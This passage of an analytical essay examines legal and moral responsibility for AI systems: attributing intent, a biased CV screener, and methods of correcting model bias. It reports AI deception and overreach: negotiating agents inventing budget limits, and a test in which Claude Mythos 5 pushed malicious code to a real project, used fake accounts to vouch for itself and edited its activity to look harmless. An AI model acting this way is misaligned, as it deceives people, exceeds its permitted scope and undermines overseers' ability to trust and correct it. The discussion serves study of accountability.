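A court could also compensate people for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld an award of £100 to a woman who had lost her chance to compete with 49 other finalists for 12 acting jobs. If each rejected applicant from group B received 31 per cent of the value of an interview, the vendor would pay the value of 180 interviews in total. But the woman had a contract with the theatre manager who ran the competition, and job applicants often have no contract with the software vendor.

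The alternative design raises a deeper problem, because making the screener fairer may move losses from one group to another instead of preventing them. A guard on a saw prevents injuries, normally without causing others. Suppose the employer can interview only the 1,020 people that the screener now recommends. Equal rates would mean 510 from each group, so 90 people from group B would gain an interview and 90 from group A would lose one. The number of rejections would stay at 980. A court that counted only rejections would find no benefit, however cheap the change was. To find one, it would have to accept that unequal treatment is a harm in itself, which is an assumption of discrimination law but not of product law.

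Experts may also disagree about which version is fairer, as they can about less discriminatory alternatives in a disparate-impact case. For instance, the vendor might hide names from the system, while the claimants want the system to ignore writing style as well. Under the European Union's directive, releasing a better version later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

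## Can the law attribute intent to a system without a mind?

Claimants in product liability and disparate-impact cases don't have to prove intent, but some other claims depend on the defendant's state of mind. Fraud usually requires a false statement by someone who knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind. A company that causes these harms through an AI system might escape liability by truthfully pointing out that none of its staff had the required state of mind and that the system may have no mind at all.

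Suppose a firm sells software through an AI sales agent. The agent tells a customer that an independent laboratory has certified the product, although the agent's files contain a letter from the laboratory refusing certification. The customer pays $200,000 for software worth $120,000. If a human salesperson had told this lie, the firm would normally be liable for fraud, even if its managers had forbidden lying and knew nothing about it. Because the salesperson here is an AI agent, the firm can argue that nobody lied.

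### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. They compare a program to an agent that acts for other people and creates risks without meaning to. They argue that the people and companies behind the program should answer for those risks, and that courts should judge their conduct by objective standards, such as how a reasonable person would have behaved.

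Courts already have two ways to avoid determining what someone actually intended. They can treat people as if they had intended whatever they knew was practically certain to follow from their actions, or they can ignore intentions and consider only whether someone took enough care. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI programs. Where necessary, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead consider whether the program's designers and users had behaved reasonably.

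Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law requires proof of intent. The requirement lets some harmful conduct go unpunished, and the best reason to accept this is that the requirement protects people's freedom. If journalists had to pay damages for every honest mistake about a politician, many would avoid writing about politicians. A program has no such freedom, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give the companies behind it the same protection.

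But fear of lawsuits can also make companies too cautious. A developer might stop its chatbot from answering any question about living politicians, and the public would lose true answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious publisher just because people want to hear what it has to say. That reply is incomplete because the malicious publisher has already failed the actual-malice test, whereas their proposal would make developers liable for mere carelessness.

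In copyright law, intent affects how much a company pays rather than whether it is liable. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed "willfully", but a program can't do anything wilfully. Ayres and Balkin would again look at the company's conduct, letting it claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement, such as filtering out long passages copied from the training data.

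### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a report of what went on in someone's head. In their view, courts infer it, impute it or even resort to fiction when they have good reason to. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had only been joking. A Virginia court enforced the contract because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer. American statutes also allow programs to make contracts that no human reviews, and the intent comes from the decision to use the program.

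Contracts are the easiest case for this theory, because people need to rely on what others appear to agree to. Jurors in a criminal trial also infer intent from conduct, but they are trying to find out what the defendant actually meant, and the defendant can try to rebut the inference. When they discuss punishment, Gervais and Nay respect this distinction between inferring a state of mind and inventing one. They reject the idea of a guilty machine and would prosecute people who knowingly exposed others to a serious and unjustified risk by releasing a system.

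People often confuse three sets of questions. Questions of status concern who is a legal person and has rights. Questions of attribution concern whose conduct counts as intentional and who is responsible for it. Questions of governance concern practical arrangements, such as regulation and insurance. A judge can decide that an AI sales agent's false statement counts as intentional in a fraud case without deciding that the agent is a person.

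Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to attribute intent:

1. **Autonomy:** the system chooses its own methods without human control at the time.
2. **Goal persistence:** it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles.
3. **Induced reliance:** its design predictably leads people to trust or depend on it.
4. **Opacity:** even its designers can't properly explain what it did.
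5. **Deployment context:** it works in a high-risk field, such as health care, or with vulnerable people, such as children.

The test's five factors have no set weights or passing score, and its proponents expect that a system could meet the threshold in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Only autonomy and persistence are evidence of anything like a purpose. The other three factors are mainly reasons for wanting someone to be liable. For example, an inscrutable program that turned hospital patients away at random would score highly on opacity and context without aiming at anything.

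### Two experiments

To test for persistence, Gervais and Nay had an AI agent build a small web server with a login system. Across 50 trials, they deliberately obstructed it with missing software, blocked files, network conflicts and corrupted settings, in varying order and severity. The agent rarely repeated a command that had failed. It usually tried another approach, sometimes switching to a different programming language, and it never switched to a different task. It succeeded most often when it faced all four problems at once. The researchers think this forced it to start afresh rather than patch its first attempt.

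Fifty trials can't rule out occasional changes of goal. An agent that changed its goal 6 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of keeping it in all 50. A bigger limitation is that the researchers gave the agent its goal. The experiment shows that the agent stuck to an assigned task, but a court deciding whether to attribute intent will often be dealing with a goal nobody assigned. The researchers also didn't compare the agent with a simpler program, such as a basic script that tries one repair after another, which would never have changed its goal either.

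In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep costs down and obtain the source code. The seller's agent had instructions to maximise revenue and protect the seller's intellectual property. They reached agreement every time, often on terms that weren't in their instructions. They also consistently misrepresented their positions, for example by inventing budget limits, although nobody had told them to.

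This experiment is more relevant to the sales agent because its agents came up with the deception themselves. A firm that knows about such results can hardly say it never imagined its own agent might mislead a customer. The experiment is weaker evidence that the agents intended to deceive. Their instructions didn't include a budget, so an agent that mentioned one may have been filling in a missing detail, as an actor would. A better test would give the agent a real budget and vary whether lying about it could lower the price. If the agent lied only when lying helped, that would be much stronger evidence of a purpose.

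Both experiments also need repeating because Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed them, ran them and did the first evaluation, all with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay treat this as a further sign of how autonomous AI has become, but it also means people played only a small part in checking the results.

### What companies can and cannot prove

Companies are the best-known precedent for attributing intent to something without a mind. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that one of its managers had arranged. An appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals. It allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew, and so to attribute to the bank knowledge that no single employee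 had.

These cases only partly support Gervais and Nay, because all the mental states in them belonged to people. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that corporate criminal liability still presupposes a culpable human whose intent the court can impute to the company. In the sales example, nobody at the firm knew about the false statement, so adding up the employees' knowledge would not show that the firm knew about it.

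In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest how a court could find the missing state of mind in the AI system itself. Their answer to Ayres and Balkin is partly that an intention may be little more than a disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what frustrates it, which a program could have without feeling anything. But they also think courts can leave that question open and choose whichever way of attributing mental states best protects people.

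A court might presume, for example, that a system knows any information it received for the task. It could also consider the system's instructions, its training and any reasoning it wrote down. The sales agent had the laboratory's letter in its files. If it had also written that the customer would buy only a certified product, the evidence of intent to deceive would be as strong as in many cases against people. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so a court shouldn't clear a system just because its written reasoning looks innocent.

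If none of this works, one proposal is to drop the mental element. A court would then consider whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities as the system would have expected the harm. This test is close to Ayres and Balkin's view, except that it applies the standard to the program's conduct rather than its makers'.

### Looking through the program

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI system's apparent goals, foresight and care, but only as evidence about the people who built and used it. They call this "operational agency" and describe it as a "permeable" legal fiction. It is supposed to let a court look past the program to those people, whereas treating a company as a person can shield the people behind the company.

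The goals built into a system stand in for its makers' intent, its ability to predict outcomes for their foresight, and its safeguards for their standard of care. A court would then draw a diagram of the people, companies and programs involved, with links showing how much each contributed to the harm. If the claim about certification was flagged as probably false in the sales agent's logs, the firm could not call the lie unforeseeable. If neither the logs nor a reasonable developer's checks could have revealed the risk, and the safeguards were sound, nobody would be at fault.

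The method works best when people deliberately built the goal into the system. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents. The US government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data and that its software used this data to keep rents high. American price-fixing law requires an agreement, which is hard to prove if the landlords never spoke to one another. A court using this method could look for the agreement in the landlords' decision to hand their data and pricing to the same program, and in features that pressured them to follow its recommendations, without needing to know what the program wanted.

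The approach is less helpful when a system learns something its makers didn't seek. For example, OpenAI's reward for playful language is evidence that the company wanted playfulness, not references to goblins. A court that treated built-in goals as evidence of intent would find that the CV screener's vendor wanted good applicants, but would find no intent to favour group A.

In another paper, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) accept that it is sometimes impossible to separate the human and machine contributions to a result. When such a result is harmful, they would not try to trace fault but would make companies or whole industries pay through strict-liability or no-fault schemes. Victims would then get compensation without anyone having to settle whose intention was behind the harm.

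### When attributed intent changes the result

All these theories make people and companies pay, so the choice between them may seem academic. It isn't when the law requires intent, because a firm may have been careful even though its system seems to have acted deliberately, or careless even though its system simply made a mistake:

| | The firm took reasonable care | The firm was careless |
|---|---|---|
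| The system's conduct looks deliberate | Liable only if the court attributes intent | Liable on either approach |
| The system made an isolated error | Not liable on either approach | Liable only under a reasonableness test |

Suppose the software firm had tested its sales agent thoroughly and told it never to make false claims. Under a reasonableness test, the firm would not be liable for fraud. Under Gervais and Nay's theory, a court could attribute an intent to deceive to the agent's conduct and hold the firm liable, as it would for a human salesperson. The customer might be able to cancel the contract either way, but a finding of fraud can bring higher damages.

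This case is awkward for Ayres and Balkin, who say that people shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The reasonableness test would let the firm do something very similar, since the firm would have to pay for a salesperson's lie but not for the program's false statement. Ayres and Balkin could avoid this by presuming that the program intended the statement's foreseeable effect. But then they too would be attributing intent, and little of their disagreement with Gervais and Nay would remain.

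Defamation cases can fall in the opposite corner of the table. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Walters could prove neither actual malice nor ordinary negligence (Tedone 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). According to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors showed that it had not been negligent. Ayres and Balkin's test would therefore probably have given the same result.

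Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the court also rejected an argument that would have amounted to strict liability. Presuming that a chatbot intends every foreseeable consequence would have the same result, because everyone can foresee that chatbots will sometimes say false things about people. This may be why Ayres and Balkin recommend negligence rather than presumed intent for defamation.

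The two approaches would give different results if a developer ignored a known fault and its chatbot then made one false statement about a public figure. The developer would be liable under a reasonableness test, but attributing intent to the chatbot would be hard to justify because a single error shows little persistence.

A case against Google may test the present rule. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with claims that Google's Bard chatbot had defamed him, including by falsely accusing him of sexual assault (Claims Journal, 2026). Google's defence relies partly on the rule that public figures like Starbuck must prove actual malice, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. A claimant can sometimes meet that standard without attributing a state of mind to the chatbot. If a company's staff know that its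 chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation and do nothing, they may have the required state of mind themselves.

### Applying the theories to the screener

For the CV screener, intent matters if applicants claim disparate treatment, because Title VII then allows extra damages of up to $300,000 per claimant from the largest employers. If the screener marks down names common in group B, and name swaps show that 180 people missed out on an interview as a result, the employer could owe up to $54 million on top of any back pay.

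Under a reasonableness test, liability would depend on what the employer and vendor did. A vendor that never tested the screener by swapping the names on a few hundred CVs would be in a weak position, since published audits have made the risk well known. A vendor that tested carefully but missed the problem would probably not be liable. Ayres and Balkin's other technique, presuming that the screener intended the foreseeable gap, fits badly with *Feeney*, which distinguishes foreseeing a harm from seeking it.

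The five factors from Gervais and Nay suggest that the screener is a much weaker candidate for attributed intent than the sales agent:

| Factor | Sales agent | CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High, because it decides what to tell customers | Low, because it only answers "yes" or "no" |
| Goal persistence | Likely if it defends the false claim when questioned | Unknown until auditors reverse what "yes" and "no" do |
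| Induced reliance | High, because the firm presents it as a representative | High for employers, but applicants have no choice |
| Opacity | Moderate, because its files and messages help explain the lie | High |
| Deployment context | Ordinary business | Access to jobs |

The screener scores best on the factors that provide the least evidence of purpose. If a court attributed discriminatory intent to it on those grounds, the court would be saying that hiring is important and the program is hard to understand, and it could say both without mentioning intent. The case for attributing intent would be stronger if the reversal test showed that the screener protects group A's advantage.

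Even then, it might seem unfair to find a careful employer liable for intentional racial discrimination. Employers are already liable for many of their managers' discriminatory decisions, but in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer doesn't owe punitive damages for such decisions if it has made good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII. A court could likewise spare an employer punitive damages if it had properly tested its screener.

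Mukherjee and Chang discuss a similar product in their analysis of the Workday lawsuit. They argue that regulators' warnings made discrimination foreseeable, and that ranking applicants by how closely they resemble people who succeeded in the past can reproduce old biases. But the claims they analyse are for disparate impact, so the case doesn't test their substitute for intent. Such a test would matter more if courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower view of disparate impact, because that view would bring intent back into these cases.

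### Does attribution lead to personhood?

Gervais and Nay give three replies to a possible objection, that a system with legally recognised intentions is a legal person in all but name. Attribution applies to one legal question at a time, so a system whose conduct counts as intentional in a fraud case doesn't thereby become capable of committing a crime or owning property. Responsibility stays with the people or company behind the system, and the system gains no rights.

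Some people would prefer to make AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, making them responsible for damage they caused, but the European Commission did not adopt the suggestion. Another proposal would treat an advanced AI system like a company with limited liability and require it to carry insurance. This would give victims a party to sue and, if the insurance was adequate, a source of money. Opponents of legal personhood reply that nobody can imprison an AI system, that it may own nothing, and that its makers could use it to avoid liability.

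O'Keefe and colleagues take a middle position: they would give AI agents legal duties without making them persons, and would require developers to design them to obey the law. They write that we blame the stabber rather than the knife, but that if a knife could tell someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. They acknowledge the ugly precedent of enslaved people, who had legal duties but no rights. They also suspect that once AI agents become important in law and business, people may be strongly tempted to grant them rights. Gervais and Nay's replies show that attribution doesn't logically require granting rights, but they can't show that it won't lead to them.

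Their second reply also assumes that someone behind the system can pay. Gervais and Nay point out that several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company sold the falsely certified software, a court could attribute the lie to the company and find that it had no money. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds for harm that is hard to trace to anyone's fault, and either could pay the customer here too.

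## Does blaming a model's values excuse its makers?

A court that attributes intent to an AI system can still hold the company behind it liable. Outside court, a company may hope to avoid blame by saying that its model "has values", which presents a design failure as something the model did by itself. The vendor of the CV screener could tell rejected applicants that the model turned out to hold values nobody at the company shares. That might be true, but the vendor still chose the model, wrote its instructions and sold it.

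Calling the screener only a tool can also be an excuse. A tool intends nothing, so people look for intentions among those who made and used it. The developer can say that it trained a general-purpose model, the vendor that it wanted to find good applicants, and the employer that it bought a popular product. All three may be telling the truth even though group B still misses 180 interviews. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described both problems in 1996, listing "many hands" and the habit of blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability.

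Both excuses assume that nobody has to answer for a harm unless someone intended it. Disparate-impact law does not require intent, and Connecticut now stops employers from using an automated system as a defence. The assumption is harder to give up in ethics, because people usually consider what someone intended before blaming them.

### A source of harm without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that a moral agent does not need free will, feelings or intentions. They call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules it follows based on experience. They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil.

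They then separate accountability from responsibility. In their terms, an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source, but it is responsible, and so deserves blame, only if it also had the right mental states. A program can therefore be accountable without being responsible. This sense of "accountable" is narrower than the one that applies to companies, since a program can't answer to applicants or compensate them.

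Floridi and Sanders suggest that people could respond to a harmful program by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from other systems, or deleting it. Engineers already do all three, and none of them requires anyone to decide whether the program deserves it.

The CV screener may not qualify as an agent under their definition, because it learns nothing from one applicant to the next. It can still be the source of the harm. A program that works on one task for hours and changes its approach when something fails fits their definition better.

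Floridi and Sanders thought one advantage of their view was that people could sometimes stop searching for a responsible individual, because the source of an evil might not be a human being. Critics saw this as excusing designers. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are part of the moral world but aren't moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own and carry those of the people who design and use them. Joanna Bryson wrote in 2010 that people own robots completely and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so nobody should describe a robot as responsible for what it does.

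*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) responded to Floridi and Sanders in their own terms, asking whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. It concluded that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even then.

The critics seem right about the search for a responsible person, but their objection doesn't defeat the distinction between being the source of a harm and being to blame for it. If the two differ, finding the source can't settle who is to blame. An investigator who traces the gap to the screener's weights still has to ask who trained them, who tested them and who kept selling the product. Johnson's account fits the screener less well than it appears to, because nobody intended the gap, so there was no human intention for the system to carry. She would have to rely on what people neglected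 to do.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine that learns behaves in ways its makers couldn't predict, there might be nobody to blame. He called this a "responsibility gap". His argument relies on the familiar principle that people are to blame only for what they could control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises it, the less people can control or intervene in what a complex technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

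The argument is most convincing about single decisions. The vendor could not have known that the screener would reject a particular applicant, but it could have run 2,000 CVs through the screener and counted the rejections. It also controlled whether to release and monitor the screener, and when to withdraw it. Selling a product whose behaviour nobody can predict is also a decision, and people can make it carelessly.

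A smaller gap remains when a careful company tested properly and the harm appeared anyway. It may be a mistake to look for someone to blame in those cases. The company can still owe an explanation and a repair, much as a driver who damages a fence without being at fault may still offer to mend it. Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, and most of what rejected applicants need doesn't depend on that.

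The responsibility gap also narrows once an audit has found the disparity. The vendor can no longer claim not to know about it, even if nobody can yet explain how the screener produces it.

### Whom people blame

Philosophers' distinctions won't protect anyone if the public ignores them. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of how people react when a company discriminates in hiring. Most participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology firm that hired almost no women. Half learned that a human resources specialist had rated women's applications lower, and the other half learned that a self-learning algorithm had.

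In the main test of outrage, with 770 participants, people were angrier about the specialist by 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a small to medium difference. A first sample of about 240 had given an unclear result, so the researchers openly enlarged it. Five further studies on race, age and sex found differences between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. The table gives average ratings from three of the studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

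| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice behind the decisions | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Outrage at the decisions | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company, before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company, afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Negative view of a company that hired few women | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Positive view of a company that hired many women | 41.9 | 50.8 |

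The difference in perceived prejudice seems to explain the gap in outrage. When the researchers adjusted for how prejudiced each participant thought the decision-maker was, the gap fell from 12 points to less than one. The adjustment doesn't prove this explanation, since participants gave both ratings in the same sitting, but it fits the worry about tools, that people are less angry about a decision when they see no ill will behind it.

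The results for the company are more mixed. Participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, so learning about the discrimination raised their outrage at AeonTech by less, 41 points compared with 49 when a person had done the screening. Final outrage was about the same in both cases, with no significant difference. In another study, participants compared two companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. Bigman and colleagues also report that people were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

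Knowing about AI didn't remove the effect. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who rated their own knowledge highest showed the largest difference between outrage at the human and outrage at the algorithm. But the same workers showed no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, investigate and hire more women. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, people may want a problem fixed even when they aren't angry about it.

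Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found the opposite about motives. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival laboratories. Given these findings, policymakers shouldn't assume that the public always sees machines as innocent.

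People's outrage also depends on what they know about the makers. In one of the eight studies, participants were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm when its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, even though the algorithm had done the same thing in either case. This suggests that describing a disparity need not weaken anyone's sense that people are behind it, if the description names those people and what they decided.

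To find out what happens when a company describes a program in more human terms, researchers could compare two descriptions of the same program rather than a program with a person. They could tell one group that the screener was "prejudiced" and another that it was "miscalibrated", keep every other fact the same, and ask both groups what the vendor owed the applicants. The language would have worked as an excuse if the first group was angrier at the screener and demanded less from the vendor, and as an accusation if that group demanded more.

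### When a developer calls its model dishonest

In 2026, a developer described its own model in human terms. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

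Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the worst run. The instructions had mistakenly put the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first, and when they failed it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. When an outside developer warned them about the code, it set up a second account to vouch for the first. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as writing, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainers didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

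Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The word helps explain the incident in a way that a purely technical description would not. The mistaken instructions help to explain why Mythos 5 left the permitted route, and Anthropic treated them as making the overreach somewhat less serious, but they don't explain why it pretended to be two people. AISI adds that when someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Calling these actions dishonest groups them together and gives testers something to look for elsewhere, which is deception whenever a person stands between the model and its goal.

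Whether it is fair to call the model dishonest depends partly on whether its processing treated the maintainers as real, since an actor who lies to another character isn't dishonest. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in simulated repeats that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to Bot Mutiny, the model's mistaken justifications always favoured the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Innocent confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction too.

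AISI said this could be "motivated reasoning", but that it would need information about the model's training to confirm it. Anthropic had already used that term, along with "recklessness", in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These descriptions led to experiments. When Anthropic replayed the run from its early stages, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. After the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of replays, and making it clear that the developers were real raised this to only 5 per cent. An engineer can conclude, without any view about the model's mind, that a warning may help before an attack starts but that something outside the model has to stop it afterwards.

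Most of the corrections didn't depend on calling the model dishonest and would be just as sensible for a model with no values at all. Anthropic asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that a task can be solved, state plainly what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

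The human terms were more useful in the search for causes. Anthropic suspected that some of its training exercises had rewarded cheating, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 such exercises. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems more than the same model did before this training, and more than several of the company's public models did. This shows that flawed training can produce such conduct, but not that it did so in July. The inquiry into the model also revealed failures by people. Anthropic reported that its staff had created training exercises faster than they could check them, and that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about the exercises.

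So the description doesn't seem to have moved responsibility away from Anthropic, at least in what the company published. Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents to "a failure of operational security" as well as to the models' conduct, and admitted that its monitoring had missed outside evaluations in particular. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Where Anthropic did limit its share of the blame, it pointed to another organisation, not the model. It wrote that its own security had not contributed to three separate incidents reported on 30 July, because they happened in an outside tester's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. That may be correct, but dividing responsibility among several organisations is the "many hands" problem, which would arise even if everyone agreed that the model was only a tool.

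Anthropic could also be candid fairly easily in this case, because the attacks failed and it was not responding to a claim for compensation. A company facing a large lawsuit would have much more reason to emphasize its model's character and say little about its own decisions.

Such a company would be taking a risk, though. Publicly calling a model dishonest puts its maker on notice, just as a dog's first bite puts its keeper on notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version cites the incidents in raising the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". If a later model deceives someone in the same way, Anthropic will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Similarly, if the screener's vendor announced that its model had learned to prefer group A, it might hope to shift the blame for past rejections, but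 it would lose its best excuse for later ones, that it could not have foreseen them.

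## How is an unwanted disparity corrected, and who sets the target?

When a vendor decides how to repair its screener's gap, the words it uses for the problem can influence where it looks. If it calls the problem "faulty output", it might fix only that case, by sending every rejected applicant from group B to a human reviewer, and leave the model alone. If its engineers say instead that the model prefers group A, they have a reason to check whether it also writes weaker references for group B, and to look for the cause in its training. OpenAI made both kinds of repair to its models' goblin habit. It discouraged the habit in its coding tool with an instruction, and it removed a reward that had helped cause it.

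Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, draw a similar contrast. They argue that existing methods are sensitive to wording because they rely on explicit biased examples or fixed swaps of group terms. They add that these methods usually suppress biased outputs without modelling the stereotype behind them. Their own method starts from the stereotype as a concept, and it reduced gender bias in three models across several kinds of test.

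### When a correction carries over

Expecting a model's leaning to be general helps engineers when several of its biases share an internal cause. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used three yes-or-no questions about race and problem-solving to find the units in a model that encode knowledge about bias. Strengthening those units also reduced other stereotypes. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) trained a Llama model against gender bias and found that its bias also fell on dimensions the training hadn't covered. Engineers who treated each biased answer as a separate fault would have little reason to look for such effects.

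Correcting one bias can worsen another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), researchers removed internal features linked to bias. One removal cut gender bias by 9.7 per cent and race bias by 9.4 per cent, but increased bias about education by 75.5 per cent. A correction may also have only a small effect on new tasks. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), a method developed on one set of programming tasks lowered the rate of bias on 32 unfamiliar tasks only from 60.0 to 54.4 per cent.

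The claim that "the model prefers group A" is best treated as a prediction to test in other tasks. If the disparity appears only in yes-or-no screening, retraining the whole model could do damage elsewhere for little benefit.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well this works as a hiring task becomes more realistic. They took real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest Black or White and male or female applicants, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

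In the simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and four openly available models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's page made little difference.

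Letting the commercial models reason before they answered removed the gap, but the gap came back when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs depended on the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning for those CVs never mentioned either. An employer that checks for bias by reading a model's explanations could easily miss it.

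Later studies give more reasons to distrust simple fixes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither of two prompts meant to reduce gender bias in hiring reliably improved on the original prompt. Hiding names may not be enough either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models anonymised CVs, set in Singapore, that differed in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and they favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and White men. Asking for an explanation seemed to make the bias worse in some cases, so a vendor can't assume that doing so always helps.

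### Further training

Training changes a model's weights, so it can correct a tendency in every product that uses them. Mazeika and colleagues used training to change a model's whole ranking of outcomes. To set the target, they simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to discuss a public question. For each A-or-B question, Llama 3.3 70B played ten Americans whose ages, jobs and other details came largely from census data. According to the paper, one randomly chosen member spoke in each of two turns, and then all ten voted.

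Mazeika and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce these votes as probabilities. If seven of the ten members chose A, the training pushed the model towards choosing A 70 per cent of the time. It did this by minimising:

Loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

Here *p* is the share of votes for A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B". A second term discouraged changes to the model's ordinary use of language. On 3,187 questions held out of training, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent. The model's political leaning also shrank.

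Training can evidently change measured preferences substantially. The result is weaker evidence about what citizens would want, because one language model played all of them. The test was also fairly easy, because the 12,745 training questions drew on only 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared about 68 times on average, so most test questions would have paired two familiar outcomes in a new way. The test questions were also all forced choices, so it is unclear whether the retrained model would give different advice or treat job applicants differently.

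Training against particular stereotypes has had mixed success. *Self-Debias* (2026) describes training the model Qwen3-8B to correct its own reasoning. Among its wrong answers on a standard test, the share that contained stereotyped reasoning fell from 29.2 to 23.1 per cent. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports a more consistent improvement. Training on systematically reworded test cases made all three models tested more resistant to bias and changed their performance on ordinary questions by no more than 1 per cent.

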